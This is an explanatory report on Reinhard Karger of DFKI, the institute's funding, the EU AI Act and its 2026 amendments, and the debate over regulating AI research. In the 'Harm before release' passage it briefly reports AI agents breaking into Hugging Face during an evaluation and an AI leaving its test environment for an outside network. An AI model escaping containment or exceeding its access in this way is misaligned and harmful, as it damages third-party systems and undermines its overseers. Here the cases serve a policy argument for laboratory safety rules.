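# Reinhard Karger on EU AI regulation and the AI Act

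## Who is Reinhard Karger, and what does the AI Act require?

Reinhard Karger is a German linguist who became corporate spokesperson of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in 2011 and comments on artificial intelligence in German media. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bases the duties of companies and public authorities on the risk that a particular use of AI poses to people. The law matters to DFKI because the institute, though funded mainly by public research grants, also develops technology for firms that have to comply with it.

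### Karger's career and present role

According to *Reinhard Karger*, a profile on the website of the German media conference Medientage, Karger studied theoretical linguistics and philosophy in Wuppertal, then worked as an assistant at the Chair of Computational Linguistics at Saarland University. Karger joined DFKI in Saarbrücken in 1993 and became its spokesperson 18 years later. Karger was also president of the German Society for Information and Knowledge from May 2014 to June 2017 and has served on the juries of several innovation and creative-industry competitions. Karger's background is in linguistics and communication rather than law or regulation.

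Karger has also been a member of DFKI's supervisory board, which oversees its management, since May 2022. DFKI still listed Karger as a member in August 2026, as the delegate of KIBG GmbH, which was one of the institute's shareholders in 2023. The seat, which an ordinary press officer would not have, ties Karger more closely to the institute's affairs.

It is less clear whether Karger is still DFKI's spokesperson. DFKI's *Press Contact* page, as it stood in May 2026, listed Karger first, as Corporate Spokesman, and Andreas Schepers as head of communications at the Berlin lab. A DFKI news item that named Karger as its contact in March 2026 had been changed by June to name Schepers, with the title Corporate Spokesman. This may indicate a handover, although DFKI had already called Schepers Corporate Spokesman on a page about a Lübeck event, as it stood in May 2024, and "Co-Corporate Spokesman"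 in a November 2025 press release (DFKI 2025). No announcement of a succession has been found, so "long-time spokesperson" is the safest description of Karger in December 2026.

### DFKI, its funders and its clients

DFKI, founded in 1988, is a non-profit public-private partnership organized as a limited company. Its *Company Profile* lists about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students, working on more than 560 projects. The institute's main sites are in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt. Its work ranges from applied basic research to prototypes and product functions, so it is closer to the market than a university department usually is.

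DFKI gets no fixed basic budget from the state and has to win its money project by project, according to its entry in the public register of organisations that lobby the German parliament and government (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The 22 public grants it declared there for 2025 add up to about €71 million. The federal research ministry gave the most, about €25.5 million, followed by the federal economics ministry with €9.1 million and the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, with €8.6 million. Six German states together contributed nearly €18 million.

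Industry pays a much smaller share, but the institute depends on it more than that share suggests. In the annual accounts for 2021, *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2021 bis zum 31.12.2021* (2023), DFKI's management put industrial clients at 9.9% of total volume, down from 13.8% the year before, and blamed the pandemic for part of the fall. Public grants often cover only some of a project's costs, and DFKI uses its margins on private contracts to cover the rest. In 2021 it put €8.8 million of its own funds into publicly supported projects. The percentages are old, but in the register DFKI still ranked commercial activity second among its sources of income for 2025, behind public grants.

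Companies also have a say in how the institute is run. Sartorius, a supplier to the pharmaceutical industry, is a shareholder, and its research chief has chaired the supervisory board since November 2025. Accenture and Airbus were also shareholders in 2023. The board's 38 members include delegates from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, SAP, Intel, Volkswagen and Bosch, as well as from ministries and universities. The AI Act applies directly to several of these firms because they sell AI systems or models in Europe, and to others because they build AI into cars and machines.

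DFKI's 2021 accounts also describe work on certification for AI systems, at both national and European level. Certification is a way of showing that a system meets set requirements, so a law full of requirements creates demand for it. The Act imposes costs on DFKI's clients but also makes some of DFKI's own expertise more valuable. DFKI therefore does not necessarily want weaker rules. Neither interest proves anything about Karger's motives, but a reader should know of both.

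### A spokesperson's remark and an institute's position

DFKI's legal representatives are its two managing directors, Antonio Krüger and Helmut Ditzer. The lobby register lists them and five professors as the people who represent the institute's interests to parliament and government. Karger is not on the list, but the register covers contact with lawmakers and ministries, not press work, so his absence does not affect his authority to speak to journalists. DFKI does little lobbying. It declared a tenth of a full-time post for it in 2025, with spending of between €10,001 and €20,000, and stated in June 2026 that its lobbying currently concerned no specific law.

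For comparison, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, another German non-profit, has declared the AI Act as a subject of its lobbying. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026) lists three of the institute's position papers, of 3, 10 and 15 pages, each with the date it was sent and the members of parliament or ministries that received it. Anyone can look up what the institute asked for and hold it to that. In an interview, by contrast, the journalist chooses the question and may shorten the reply, and the speaker can mix the employer's view with a personal one without saying which is which.

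In an editorial in the August 2026 issue of its magazine (*Wie KI sich in der Welt orientiert*), DFKI argued that transparency, the ability to intervene and human oversight become central once AI systems plan and act for themselves. The AI Act also requires human oversight of some systems, but someone can share that aim and still think the law's scope or deadlines are wrong, so the editorial is not a position on the Act. Likewise, a comment by Karger is evidence of how a well-placed representative of DFKI sees the law, but it is the institute's position only if the management has adopted it.

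### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. The same image-recognition method can be almost free of duties when it sorts holiday photographs and subject to heavy ones when it helps a doctor to diagnose cancer. Accounts of this risk-based approach usually distinguish four levels:

- **Banned uses.** Nobody may sell or use AI for certain purposes. One is social scoring: rating people by their behaviour in a way that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages.
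- **High-risk systems.** Companies may sell these systems only if they meet set requirements. Software that screens job applicants is an example.
- **Uses with transparency duties.** A company that offers a chatbot has to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
- **Everything else.** A spam filter carries no special duties under the Act.

The levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants must meet the high-risk requirements and also disclose that it is a machine.

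Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). AI that serves as a safety component in a machine or medical device can also count as high-risk because EU safety law already covers the product.

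General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because their makers cannot know every way others will use them. The Act therefore gives the companies that supply these models separate duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

A company's duties under the AI Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses a system in its own work. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applications and a hospital uses it to hire nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The firm has to manage the program's risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and design the program so that a person can oversee it. The hospital has fewer duties. It has to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of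 oversight, and monitor how the program performs. Importers and distributors also have duties. Cooley (2026), a law firm, stresses that the Act applies globally. An American company that sells into the EU is therefore covered.

These roles matter for DFKI's contract work because a company also counts as a provider if it has someone else develop a system and then sells it under its own name. When a manufacturer commissions software from DFKI and puts its own brand on it, the manufacturer is normally accountable to the authorities. The Act exempts scientific research and development before market release.

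### The timetable in December 2026

The date of any comment on the AI Act matters, because the law has kept changing. The Commission proposed it in 2021, Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024, and they amended it in 2026, days before its most demanding part was due to apply.

The amendment began with the digital omnibus, a package of changes to several EU digital laws that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The part on AI became a separate law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026), and the regulation is dated 8 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU published it on 24 July and that it entered into force on 27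 July. Without the amendment, the high-risk rules would have applied six days later.

The omnibus mainly postponed those rules. Leaseurope (2026), which represents the European leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms the 2027 date for the uses in Annex III. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

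| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including the one on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to disclose chatbots; originally also the high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The two bans that the omnibus added |
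| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products |

Besides moving dates, the omnibus widens the legal basis on which companies may process personal data to detect bias in their systems, and it gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). White & Case add that some categories of business face lighter requirements. National Law Review warns companies against treating these changes as a general pause in regulation. As the table shows, the bans and the rules for general-purpose models already apply. But a firm that sells software for screening job applicants has another year before the requirements for such software apply. As of December 2026, nobody in Europe has had to work under the high-risk rules, so predictions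 about their cost or benefit are still untested.

### Germany's implementing law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in Germany directly. Germany still needs its own law to decide which authorities enforce the Act and how they punish violations. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to settle this, and Germany missed the deadline. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, a briefing for journalists, attributes the delay to the early end of the governing coalition in late 2024. In September 2025, the digital ministry produced a draft naming the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks, as the central authority for the AI Act.

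The federal cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, which opened the parliamentary stage. The bill becomes law only after the Bundestag has voted on it. The appliedAI Institute's register entry of 1 July 2026 mentions the cabinet decision but no later step, and it is unconfirmed whether the Bundestag has passed the bill since then. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, but the first bans have applied since February 2025. Until the implementing law takes effect, companies in Germany have to obey these bans, but no national authority has full powers to check that they do.

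## Should the law govern the use of AI and leave research free?

A common position in the European debate is that lawmakers should regulate the use of AI and leave research alone. The AI Act mostly follows this principle, with some important exceptions. It is uncertain whether Karger shares it. Karger has no known published statement on the Act's risk levels, on banning or permitting particular uses, on regulating research, or on the 2023 calls for a pause in AI training. Karger may have discussed these topics on radio or television, which often leave no written record. The closest printed comment is a short passage about law in a January 2024 newspaper article, which does not mention the AI Act.

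### Karger on machines and rules

Karger has long described AI as a tool. In an interview with eco, the German internet industry association, published in English in dotmagazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said that the machine has "no instincts, no feelings and no will" and compared it to a bicycle, which stays locked up outside a café while the cyclist's partner comes inside. In *Künstliche Intelligenz + Mensch* (2019), his slides for the German energy-research society DGMK, Karger summed up the relationship between AI and people as "Zusammen unschlagbar!" ("Unbeatable together!").

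Karger drew no legal conclusion from the bicycle comparison, and none follows from it. German traffic law regulates how cyclists ride and also requires bicycles to have brakes, a bell and lights. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can want rules for its users, its makers, or both.

The passage about law appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), a national daily, on 2 January 2024. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Uniqueness*, Karger (2024) argues that morality works by restraining people's desires. People can restrain themselves because they have feelings and can see a situation from someone else's perspective. Karger argues that machines lack both abilities, so it makes no sense to address moral demands to them. But machines are supposed to work alongside people, so "specifications, rules, or laws", in DFKI's English translation, must keep their actions appropriate. Ethical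 questions about AI applications are therefore questions for "developers, providers, users, and regulators".

Users are only one of the four groups on that list. If Karger thought responsibility began only when someone used a system, he would have little reason to name developers. But the list is about ethical questions, and a person can have an ethical responsibility without a legal duty.

The German constitution, the Basic Law, gives people a general freedom of action, under which "everything is permitted that is not prohibited". Karger thinks it would be a mistake to apply this principle to machines, because they differ so much from people in strength, endurance and speed. A machine that pursues a single goal could cause a social disaster without breaking any existing prohibition. This view is in some tension with the AI Act, which attaches no special duties to uses it does not list. But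 Karger's passage is too brief to count as a criticism of the Act, and it concerns how machines may act, whereas the Act mostly concerns what companies may sell and how their customers may use it.

Karger thinks the acceptable level of error depends on the use. The 2024 article accepts neural networks for tasks where a possibly correct result is good enough, often with a person checking it. For decisions, it calls for systems that can explain their results formally, because only these allow strong guarantees and certificates. In *Chatbots are not conversation partners*, published in the FAZ on 6 January, Karger (2025) advised people to use machine translation only if they could judge the quality of the result.

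This resembles the Act's risk-based approach, but the Act's risk levels depend mainly on how much harm a use could do, whereas Karger is concerned with whether the user can check the output. The two criteria often agree. A recruiter who lets a program rank 500 applicants cannot easily check the ranking, and a bad ranking can cost people jobs. The criteria differ when someone asks a chatbot an ordinary factual question. For this use, the Act mainly requires the company to disclose that the chatbot is a machine. Karger worries that users will mistake its output for assertions that someone stands behind, and writes that "this creates a social danger". Disclosure does little about that, since people can know they are talking to a machine and still believe it. As a technical remedy, Karger proposes combining language models with systems that draw conclusions by explicit rules.

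Karger has asked for funding and a clear goal for research. In *The Brain is not the Benchmark* (FAZ, 12 January 2026), Karger (2026) considers two ways to deal with unreliable chatbots. One is to persuade people to check every answer. Reaching Germany's roughly 60 million eligible voters at ten euros each would cost about €600 million, with no certainty that they would change their habits. The other is to spend the same sum on making AI reliable, through a public-private partnership with nine months of preparation and two years of work. Karger prefers the second, under the heading "Tool improvement is more effective than behavioral change".

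The article does not discuss regulation, but its reasoning is a problem for any law that relies on users to be careful. It is less of a problem for the AI Act, because Karger compares research with an information campaign, and a company facing a fine has a much stronger reason to change its behaviour than a voter who receives a leaflet.

A statement from Karger on the 2023 pause letter would have been the clearest evidence of his views on restricting research. *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (Spies, 2023) reports that the letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called on laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Such a pause would restrict development regardless of how the systems were to be used. Karger's DFKI colleague Georg Rehm immediately rejected the letter, calling it "nothing but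 hype" on a mailing list on 30 March 2023 (Rehm, 2023), but that was his own opinion. Karger's later articles are sceptical that more data and computing power alone will produce human-level intelligence, but this does not show whether he would want the state to stop a training run.

### The case for regulating use

The main argument for regulating use is that the same technique can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. A rule about the technique has to treat both cases alike, so it either blocks harmless uses or allows harmful ones. Such a rule also becomes outdated quickly, because developers can switch to a method that lawmakers did not think of. A rule about use, such as a ban on secretly scoring job applicants by their facial expressions, still makes sense when the software changes.

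Another reason to leave research free is that people use it to find out whether a technique works and what damage it can do. A ban on studying emotion recognition, for example, would also stop studies that expose its errors.

Germany also has a constitutional reason to leave research free. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law guarantees freedom of research. Parliament has a general power to limit many other basic rights by ordinary statute, but it can restrict research only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific freedom. Commercial use of AI has weaker protection, so the state needs less of a reason to regulate it.

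Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI and a colleague of Karger's, sees deployment as the most pressing problem. In Müller's interview with him at the 2026 IJCAI conference in Bremen, *We’re Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, he warned that highly capable systems are going into use before society has established safeguards and meaningful oversight. His warning supports rules on deployment, but it does not by itself show that research needs none.

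### Emotion recognition in three settings

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes voices and faces. A program that infers from people's voices whether they are angry would fit this definition, and the law's requirements for it depend on where it runs.

In a laboratory, a university team builds the program to study how anger changes speech and tests it on volunteers. If the team developed the program solely for scientific research, the Act does not apply, but data protection law and the usual ethical standards for research on people still do.

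**In a workplace.** A call centre uses the program to monitor how its employees feel. Article 5(1)(f) bans both this use and selling the program for it, except for medical or safety reasons. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions under the Act, so a system that detects a pilot's fatigue is not an emotion recognition system. Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025) sets out the Act's articles with their recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the rules. Recital 44 gives two reasons for this ban. The scientific basis of emotion recognition is doubtful, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Employees are also in a weak position to object to their employer.

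The same call centre uses the program to detect angry customers and pass them to experienced staff. The Act permits this, but Annex III of the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024) lists emotion recognition, so the program is normally a high-risk system. The full requirements for it will apply from December 2027, but Article 50(3) already requires the call centre to tell callers that the program is running.

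So during the same telephone call, the company may analyse the caller's voice but not the employee's. A rule about the technique alone could not make that distinction. The ban covers the seller as well as the employer, so regulating use can also mean regulating sellers.

### Where the research exemption ends

The research exemption consists of two rules. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This covers the university's study of anger. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. It therefore protects a company working on a commercial product, and it matters more for DFKI's work with industry. The European Commission confirms in its published Q&A on the Act that the exemption includes building prototypes.

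Recital 25 states that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. It also limits the research exemption, so an ordinary commercial AI system that a laboratory buys and uses in a study is not exempt merely because researchers are using it.

The exemption for product development ends when someone sells the system. Under the Act, it can also end without a sale, when a provider puts the system into service by supplying it to a deployer for first use or by using it itself for its intended purpose. If DFKI hands a prototype to a manufacturer for testing in a closed laboratory, the exemption still holds, but it ends if the manufacturer starts using the prototype to select job applicants. Giving software away can also end the exemption, because free distribution counts as supply to the market when it is part of a commercial activity.

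Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. In the 2024 text, Article 60 lets companies test most Annex III systems in this way before release, on certain conditions:

- The company submits a test plan to the supervisory authority and obtains its approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, this normally counts as approval.
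- Participants normally have to give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time.
- The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.
- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six more.

These conditions do not override the bans. A company that wants to sell emotion recognition to employers cannot avoid the ban by describing a trial on its own staff as development. The rules are less clear for a purely scientific study that a university runs in a real workplace. The limit on real-world testing appears only in Article 2(8), so a system that exists solely for research may still be exempt under Article 2(6). A cautious research team would get legal advice first, which costs money even if the answer is favourable.

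### Rules that start with the model

Articles 51 to 55 of the Act, which cover general-purpose AI models, depart furthest from the idea that the law should govern only the use of AI. Providers of these models have duties whether customers use them to write poems or to draft medical reports. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission, providers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of these duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

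A systemic risk, roughly, is a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the training total for a language model as

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

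where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. A thousand of them would need more than nine months to reach 10^25. Few research institutes could afford this, so in practice the threshold mostly concerns large companies.

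Article 55 requires the provider of a model above the threshold to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also add a model to the group on other grounds, such as its number of users.

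The threshold is a crude measure, because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less computing power. But computing power is easy to count before anyone knows what a model can do. The practical argument for having such a rule anyway is that one model can end up in thousands of products, whose makers usually cannot inspect its training or repair its faults. It is cheaper and more effective for the provider to do both once.

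Even these rules mostly leave research free. They apply in full only when a provider puts the model on the market. The main exception is that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs far in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, but they don't need permission to continue.

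### Harm before release

The strongest objection to leaving research free is that an AI system can do harm before anyone releases it. This matters more as developers test systems that can act on computers on their own. The independent evaluator METR described in August 2026 how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation that July. A law that applies only once a product is sold or used comes too late for such a case. There is no record of anyone putting this objection to Karger, and the reply that follows is not Karger's.

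Part of the reply is that other laws already cover the harm. Breaking into computers is illegal whatever the purpose, and a laboratory that carelessly causes damage may have to pay for it. Kipker (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an AI that left its test environment and entered an outside network, and attributes such incidents mainly to human error and missing technical safeguards. If that is right, lawmakers can require better safeguards without restricting what researchers may study.

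Existing law is weaker here than it first appears. The German offence of unauthorised access to data requires intent, so it does not cover a laboratory whose agents escape by accident. Victims can still claim damages, but only after the harm is done, and damages help little if the harm is very large or irreversible. Security rules that apply in advance are a better answer. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already obliges many larger organisations, including some that do applied research for commercial purposes, to manage the risks to their computer systems. But the directive was designed mainly to keep attackers out, and a laboratory that tests AI agents also has to prevent the agents from escaping.

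German law has a precedent for such rules. Laboratories need a permit to work with dangerous pathogens, and genetic engineering laboratories have to follow containment rules at one of four safety levels. Biologists still have constitutional freedom of research. Similar rules for AI laboratories could require isolated test environments, limits on internet access and prompt reporting of escapes, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. The AI Act does little of this before release. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to consider risks that arise from development, but a company that tests a new model internally and never puts it on the market can fall outside that duty.

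## Does Karger think regulation holds back German and European research?

In the three FAZ articles discussed above, published between January 2024 and January 2026, Karger does not say that regulation holds back German or European research. None of the articles criticizes bureaucracy or compares Europe with the United States or China, though Karger may have done so elsewhere. The obstacles to research they name are a one-sided choice of method and too little money, staff and focus.

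### What Karger thinks research lacks

Karger complains mainly about research method. In 2025 he wrote that language models treat language as a string of probable words, and that the dominance of this approach "hinders the development of solutions" in which people and machines could exchange knowledge. A year earlier, he described how researchers who build systems that follow explicit rules compete with those who build neural networks for careers, recognition and funds. He hoped that public funders and private investors would together give research on trustworthy AI enough money and people.

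This diagnosis looks weaker now than when Karger wrote it. In September, Hochwarth (2026) reported in *10.000 KI-Agenten lösen Navier-Stokes-Rätsel* that 10,000 AI agents had produced a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such work takes long chains of reasoning. But an ordinary chatbot can still give wrong answers, which was Karger's practical worry. AI systems for mathematics often pair a language model with a program that checks each step, which is close to the combination Karger recommends.

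Karger has written only briefly about European independence. In *The Brain is not the Benchmark — Humans are*, Karger (2026) calls the proposed €600 million project for reliable AI "geostrategically necessary" and expects it to bring "a new era of success for the European information economy". He does not explain what the strategic danger is. He wants the money to go mainly into people. Preparation was to begin in April 2026 and the work in January 2027, so that voters could use the result in the 2029 federal election. Spread evenly over two years, the budget would be €300 million a year, more than four times the public grants that DFKI declared for 2025.

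The AI Act would hardly hinder such a project before the release, because of the research exemption. After that, the disclosure duty for chatbots would apply, as would the provider's duties if the project had trained its own general-purpose model. The budget is large enough to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold for the stricter provider duties, since that much computation would cost about €21 million at a rental price of €3 an hour for an H100 chip. Annex III also lists AI intended to influence how people vote. A neutral information service for voters should fall outside that entry, but its operators would want a lawyer to confirm this.

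### What Karger's colleagues have said

Other people at DFKI have talked about regulation much more directly. Aljoscha Burchardt, a principal researcher at its Berlin lab, gave the sharpest warning. In Table.Media's *AI Act* (September 2023), he said that if the legislation went really badly, a simple customer chatbot would come with "a boatload of documentation and information requirements", which would stifle innovation.

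Burchardt was describing a worst case three months before the negotiators agreed on the law, and it did not come about for ordinary chatbots. A shop that buys a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries has few duties, unless it also uses it to decide which customers may buy on credit, which is a high-risk use. Burchardt's warning also concerned businesses that use AI, and did not claim that the Act would stop researchers from studying chatbots.

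Antonio Krüger, DFKI's chief executive, has supported regulation conditionally. In August 2022, he said that regulation must not stifle innovation, but that the planned law could make Europe a pioneer worldwide (Visser, 2022, *Antonio Krüger*). In an article for the Handelsblatt Journal, written while the EU was still working on the Act, he calls the law good news for Europe as long as it makes developers more transparent and so protects users. One section is headed "Regulierung hilft, Überregulierung schadet" ("Regulation helps, over-regulation harms").

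The reasoning in that article is close to Karger's argument about machines and morality. Krüger argues that train passengers trust the driver partly because the driver would be the first victim of a crash, whereas a machine has no idea of self-interest. But Krüger also discusses a particular law and the point at which it would become harmful, while Karger says only that rules are needed in general and never says how much regulation would be too much.

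Krüger also sees a commercial benefit in rules. According to DFKI, he said at the trade fair GITEX Europe that companies with trustworthy AI would profit from regulatory certainty and growing demand abroad, and he called for more investment to make Europe technologically independent. In January 2025 he asked for investment in safety technology alongside regulation. Karger also wants public and private money for trustworthy AI, but he expects trust to come mostly from better technology, while Krüger thinks the legal framework also helps create it.

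Kristian Kersting, a professor at TU Darmstadt who also works with DFKI, is optimistic about research itself. *We are at the very forefront of research* (Lüber, 2025), an interview that takes its title from his assessment, places Europe's strength in practical business applications. If he is right, it is hard to argue that regulation has already seriously damaged European research. However, an interview on a website that promotes Germany abroad is weak evidence, and hardly any of the Act applied in March 2025.

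### How a law for companies can reach the laboratory

Since the Act exempts most research, any harm to research has to be indirect, for example through lost contract work. A machine manufacturer that fears the cost of certifying a product may never commission the prototype from DFKI, which then loses the contract and its margin. At industry's 2021 share of DFKI's work, losing a quarter of its industry contracts would directly reduce DFKI's volume by about 2.5%. The total loss would be somewhat larger, because the missing margins would make it harder to take on public projects.

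Regulation can also affect researchers through start-ups, since the exemption no longer covers a researcher who founds a company to sell an invention. Borderline projects need legal advice, which can delay them even when they are lawful.

But regulation also creates research topics and customers. DFKI's *Hannover Messe 2026* (2026) includes among its exhibits LegalEyes, a transparent AI system for legal texts and compliance. Such demand may partly explain why applied research institutes are less hostile to the Act than some of their clients. Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Fraunhofer begrüßt geplantes Gesetz zur Durchführung der EU-KI-Verordnung in Deutschland* (2025) welcomed the draft of Germany's implementing law under the heading "Innovation, Souveränität und Transfer" ("innovation, sovereignty and transfer"). Fraunhofer is much larger than DFKI, but it is also partly funded by industrial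 contracts.

### The Bertelsmann Stiftung's interviews

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a study of these burdens in autumn 2025. It drew on 15 interviews and a 15-person workshop, and had support from the German AI Association, which represents AI companies. Its main subjects include the overlap between the AI Act and other laws, and the situation of small firms.

Overlap between laws is easiest to see in medicine. A company that sells software for finding tumours has to comply with medical device law, data protection law and the AI Act. Each requires some form of risk assessment or documentation, but they use different terms and sometimes involve different authorities. Before the AI Act was adopted, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker raised its overlap with existing laws in the Science Media Center's press briefing *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024).

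Such costs burden small firms more because many are fixed. If the paperwork for a high-risk system costs €200,000, it takes up 20% of a start-up's €1 million budget but only 0.2% of a large company's €100 million budget.

Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses supporting small firms, clarifying technical standards and postponing the high-risk rules, which the omnibus has since done. It also covers companies that adapt someone else's model, as start-ups and research institutes often do. The passage on the research exemption takes up less than a page (p. 53) in a study of more than 60 pages, which suggests that research was a minor concern compared with the problems of companies.

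Interviews like these can show how a rule causes trouble, but not how common the trouble is. A single developer who explains why two sets of documentation contradict each other has shown lawmakers a real problem, however many others were asked. But even if the 15 people had been a random sample, a difficulty that none of them mentioned could still affect almost a fifth of the organisations concerned, since a difficulty affecting 18% of them would have about a 5% chance of going unmentioned (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). People who agree to an interview about simplifying a law are also more likely than others to have complaints about it.

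The study also can't measure the Act's effect on research, because the high-risk rules were not yet in force and people could only describe their preparations and expectations. A proper test would compare research projects, staff and start-ups in Europe with those in similar countries, before and after the rules apply. Even then, it would be hard to separate the law's effect from the effect of a shortage of computing power.

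### Computing power, capital and staff

That shortage is large. In an interview published by FAZ Konferenzen (2026), the economist Monika Schnitzer said that Europe has 5% of the world's computing capacity but 20% of its economic output. She also wants Europe to have its own capacity so that foreign companies do not control sensitive and security-related applications.

A report by KIRA, a Berlin think tank, estimates what Germany alone would need by the end of 2028, measured in Nvidia H100 chips:

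| Goal | H100 equivalents | Electrical capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some sectors | 850,000 | 0.8 GW |
| Use AI in all sectors | 3.4 million | 3.4 GW |
| Use AI in all sectors and train leading models | 6 million | 5.9 GW |

Training leading models would therefore take 2.6 million chips on top of those needed for using AI, three times the total in the most modest plan. Karger's €600 million would come to about €700 for each chip in that plan, while an H100 costs tens of thousands of euros. His proposal makes sense only if better ideas can replace a lot of computing power. If Schnitzer and KIRA are right about what Europe lacks, investing mainly in people will not be enough.

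Electricity is a further limit, unrelated to the AI Act. Germany wants to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030, but von Rekowski (2026) reports in *Zu wenig Strom für KI* that data centres in Frankfurt, Berlin and eastern Germany have requested many times the available grid capacity.

The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) has set out how Germany should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Its first five recommendations concern data centres, venture capital, access to data, public spending and skilled staff. In some of them, Bitkom asks for simpler rules, particularly for building data centres and using data. A researcher's complaints about bureaucracy can therefore be justified even if the AI Act is not the cause.

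Some official sources also blame regulation in general. The *Abschlussbericht* (final report) of the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a German commission on competition and AI, opens with a call to unleash progress instead of slowing it down, and argues for a legal framework that leaves companies more freedom. But it also asks for better infrastructure and fair access to data and computing power. None of these sources measures how much each cause contributes, but they make it implausible that relaxing the AI Act alone would close the gap with the United States and China.

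### The case for binding rules

Some scholars reject the idea that voluntary commitments would be better for Europe. One is Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, who discussed the law with Hacker in Science Media Center's *AI Act* (2023), a briefing held in the last days of the negotiations. Shortly before the briefing, Germany, France and Italy had proposed that makers of large models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding requirements.

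The argument against relying on such codes is that a company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A developer that spends six months on testing can lose customers to one that spends none, and a binding rule removes that disadvantage. People harmed by a faulty system, such as rejected job applicants, usually have no contract with its developer and no say in a voluntary code. American and Chinese companies also have to follow the Act when they sell in Europe, so foreign competition weakens this argument less than it may seem to. European start-ups still have a disadvantage, since most of them sell at home first, while an American start-up can grow in its own market before dealing with European law.

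Binding rules also help companies know what to expect. In Meinungsbarometer.info's *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren*, an expert debate held while the EU was drafting the law, Jason Chumtong of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung presented legal certainty as a possible competitive advantage. In January 2024, when Germany's approval of the Act was in doubt, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband (2024)) criticised its definition of AI but warned that the Act's failure could do more damage, because months of uncertainty would delay AI products in conventional industries.

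That benefit depends on clear rules and competent authorities. In a later Science Media Center briefing, Hacker praised the German government's plan to give companies a single point of contact at the Bundesnetzagentur, though he also criticized the draft. Repeated changes to the timetable make the law less certain. A firm that prepared early for the high-risk rules of August 2026 spent money that its less diligent competitors could put off spending.

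### The 2026 dispute over industrial AI

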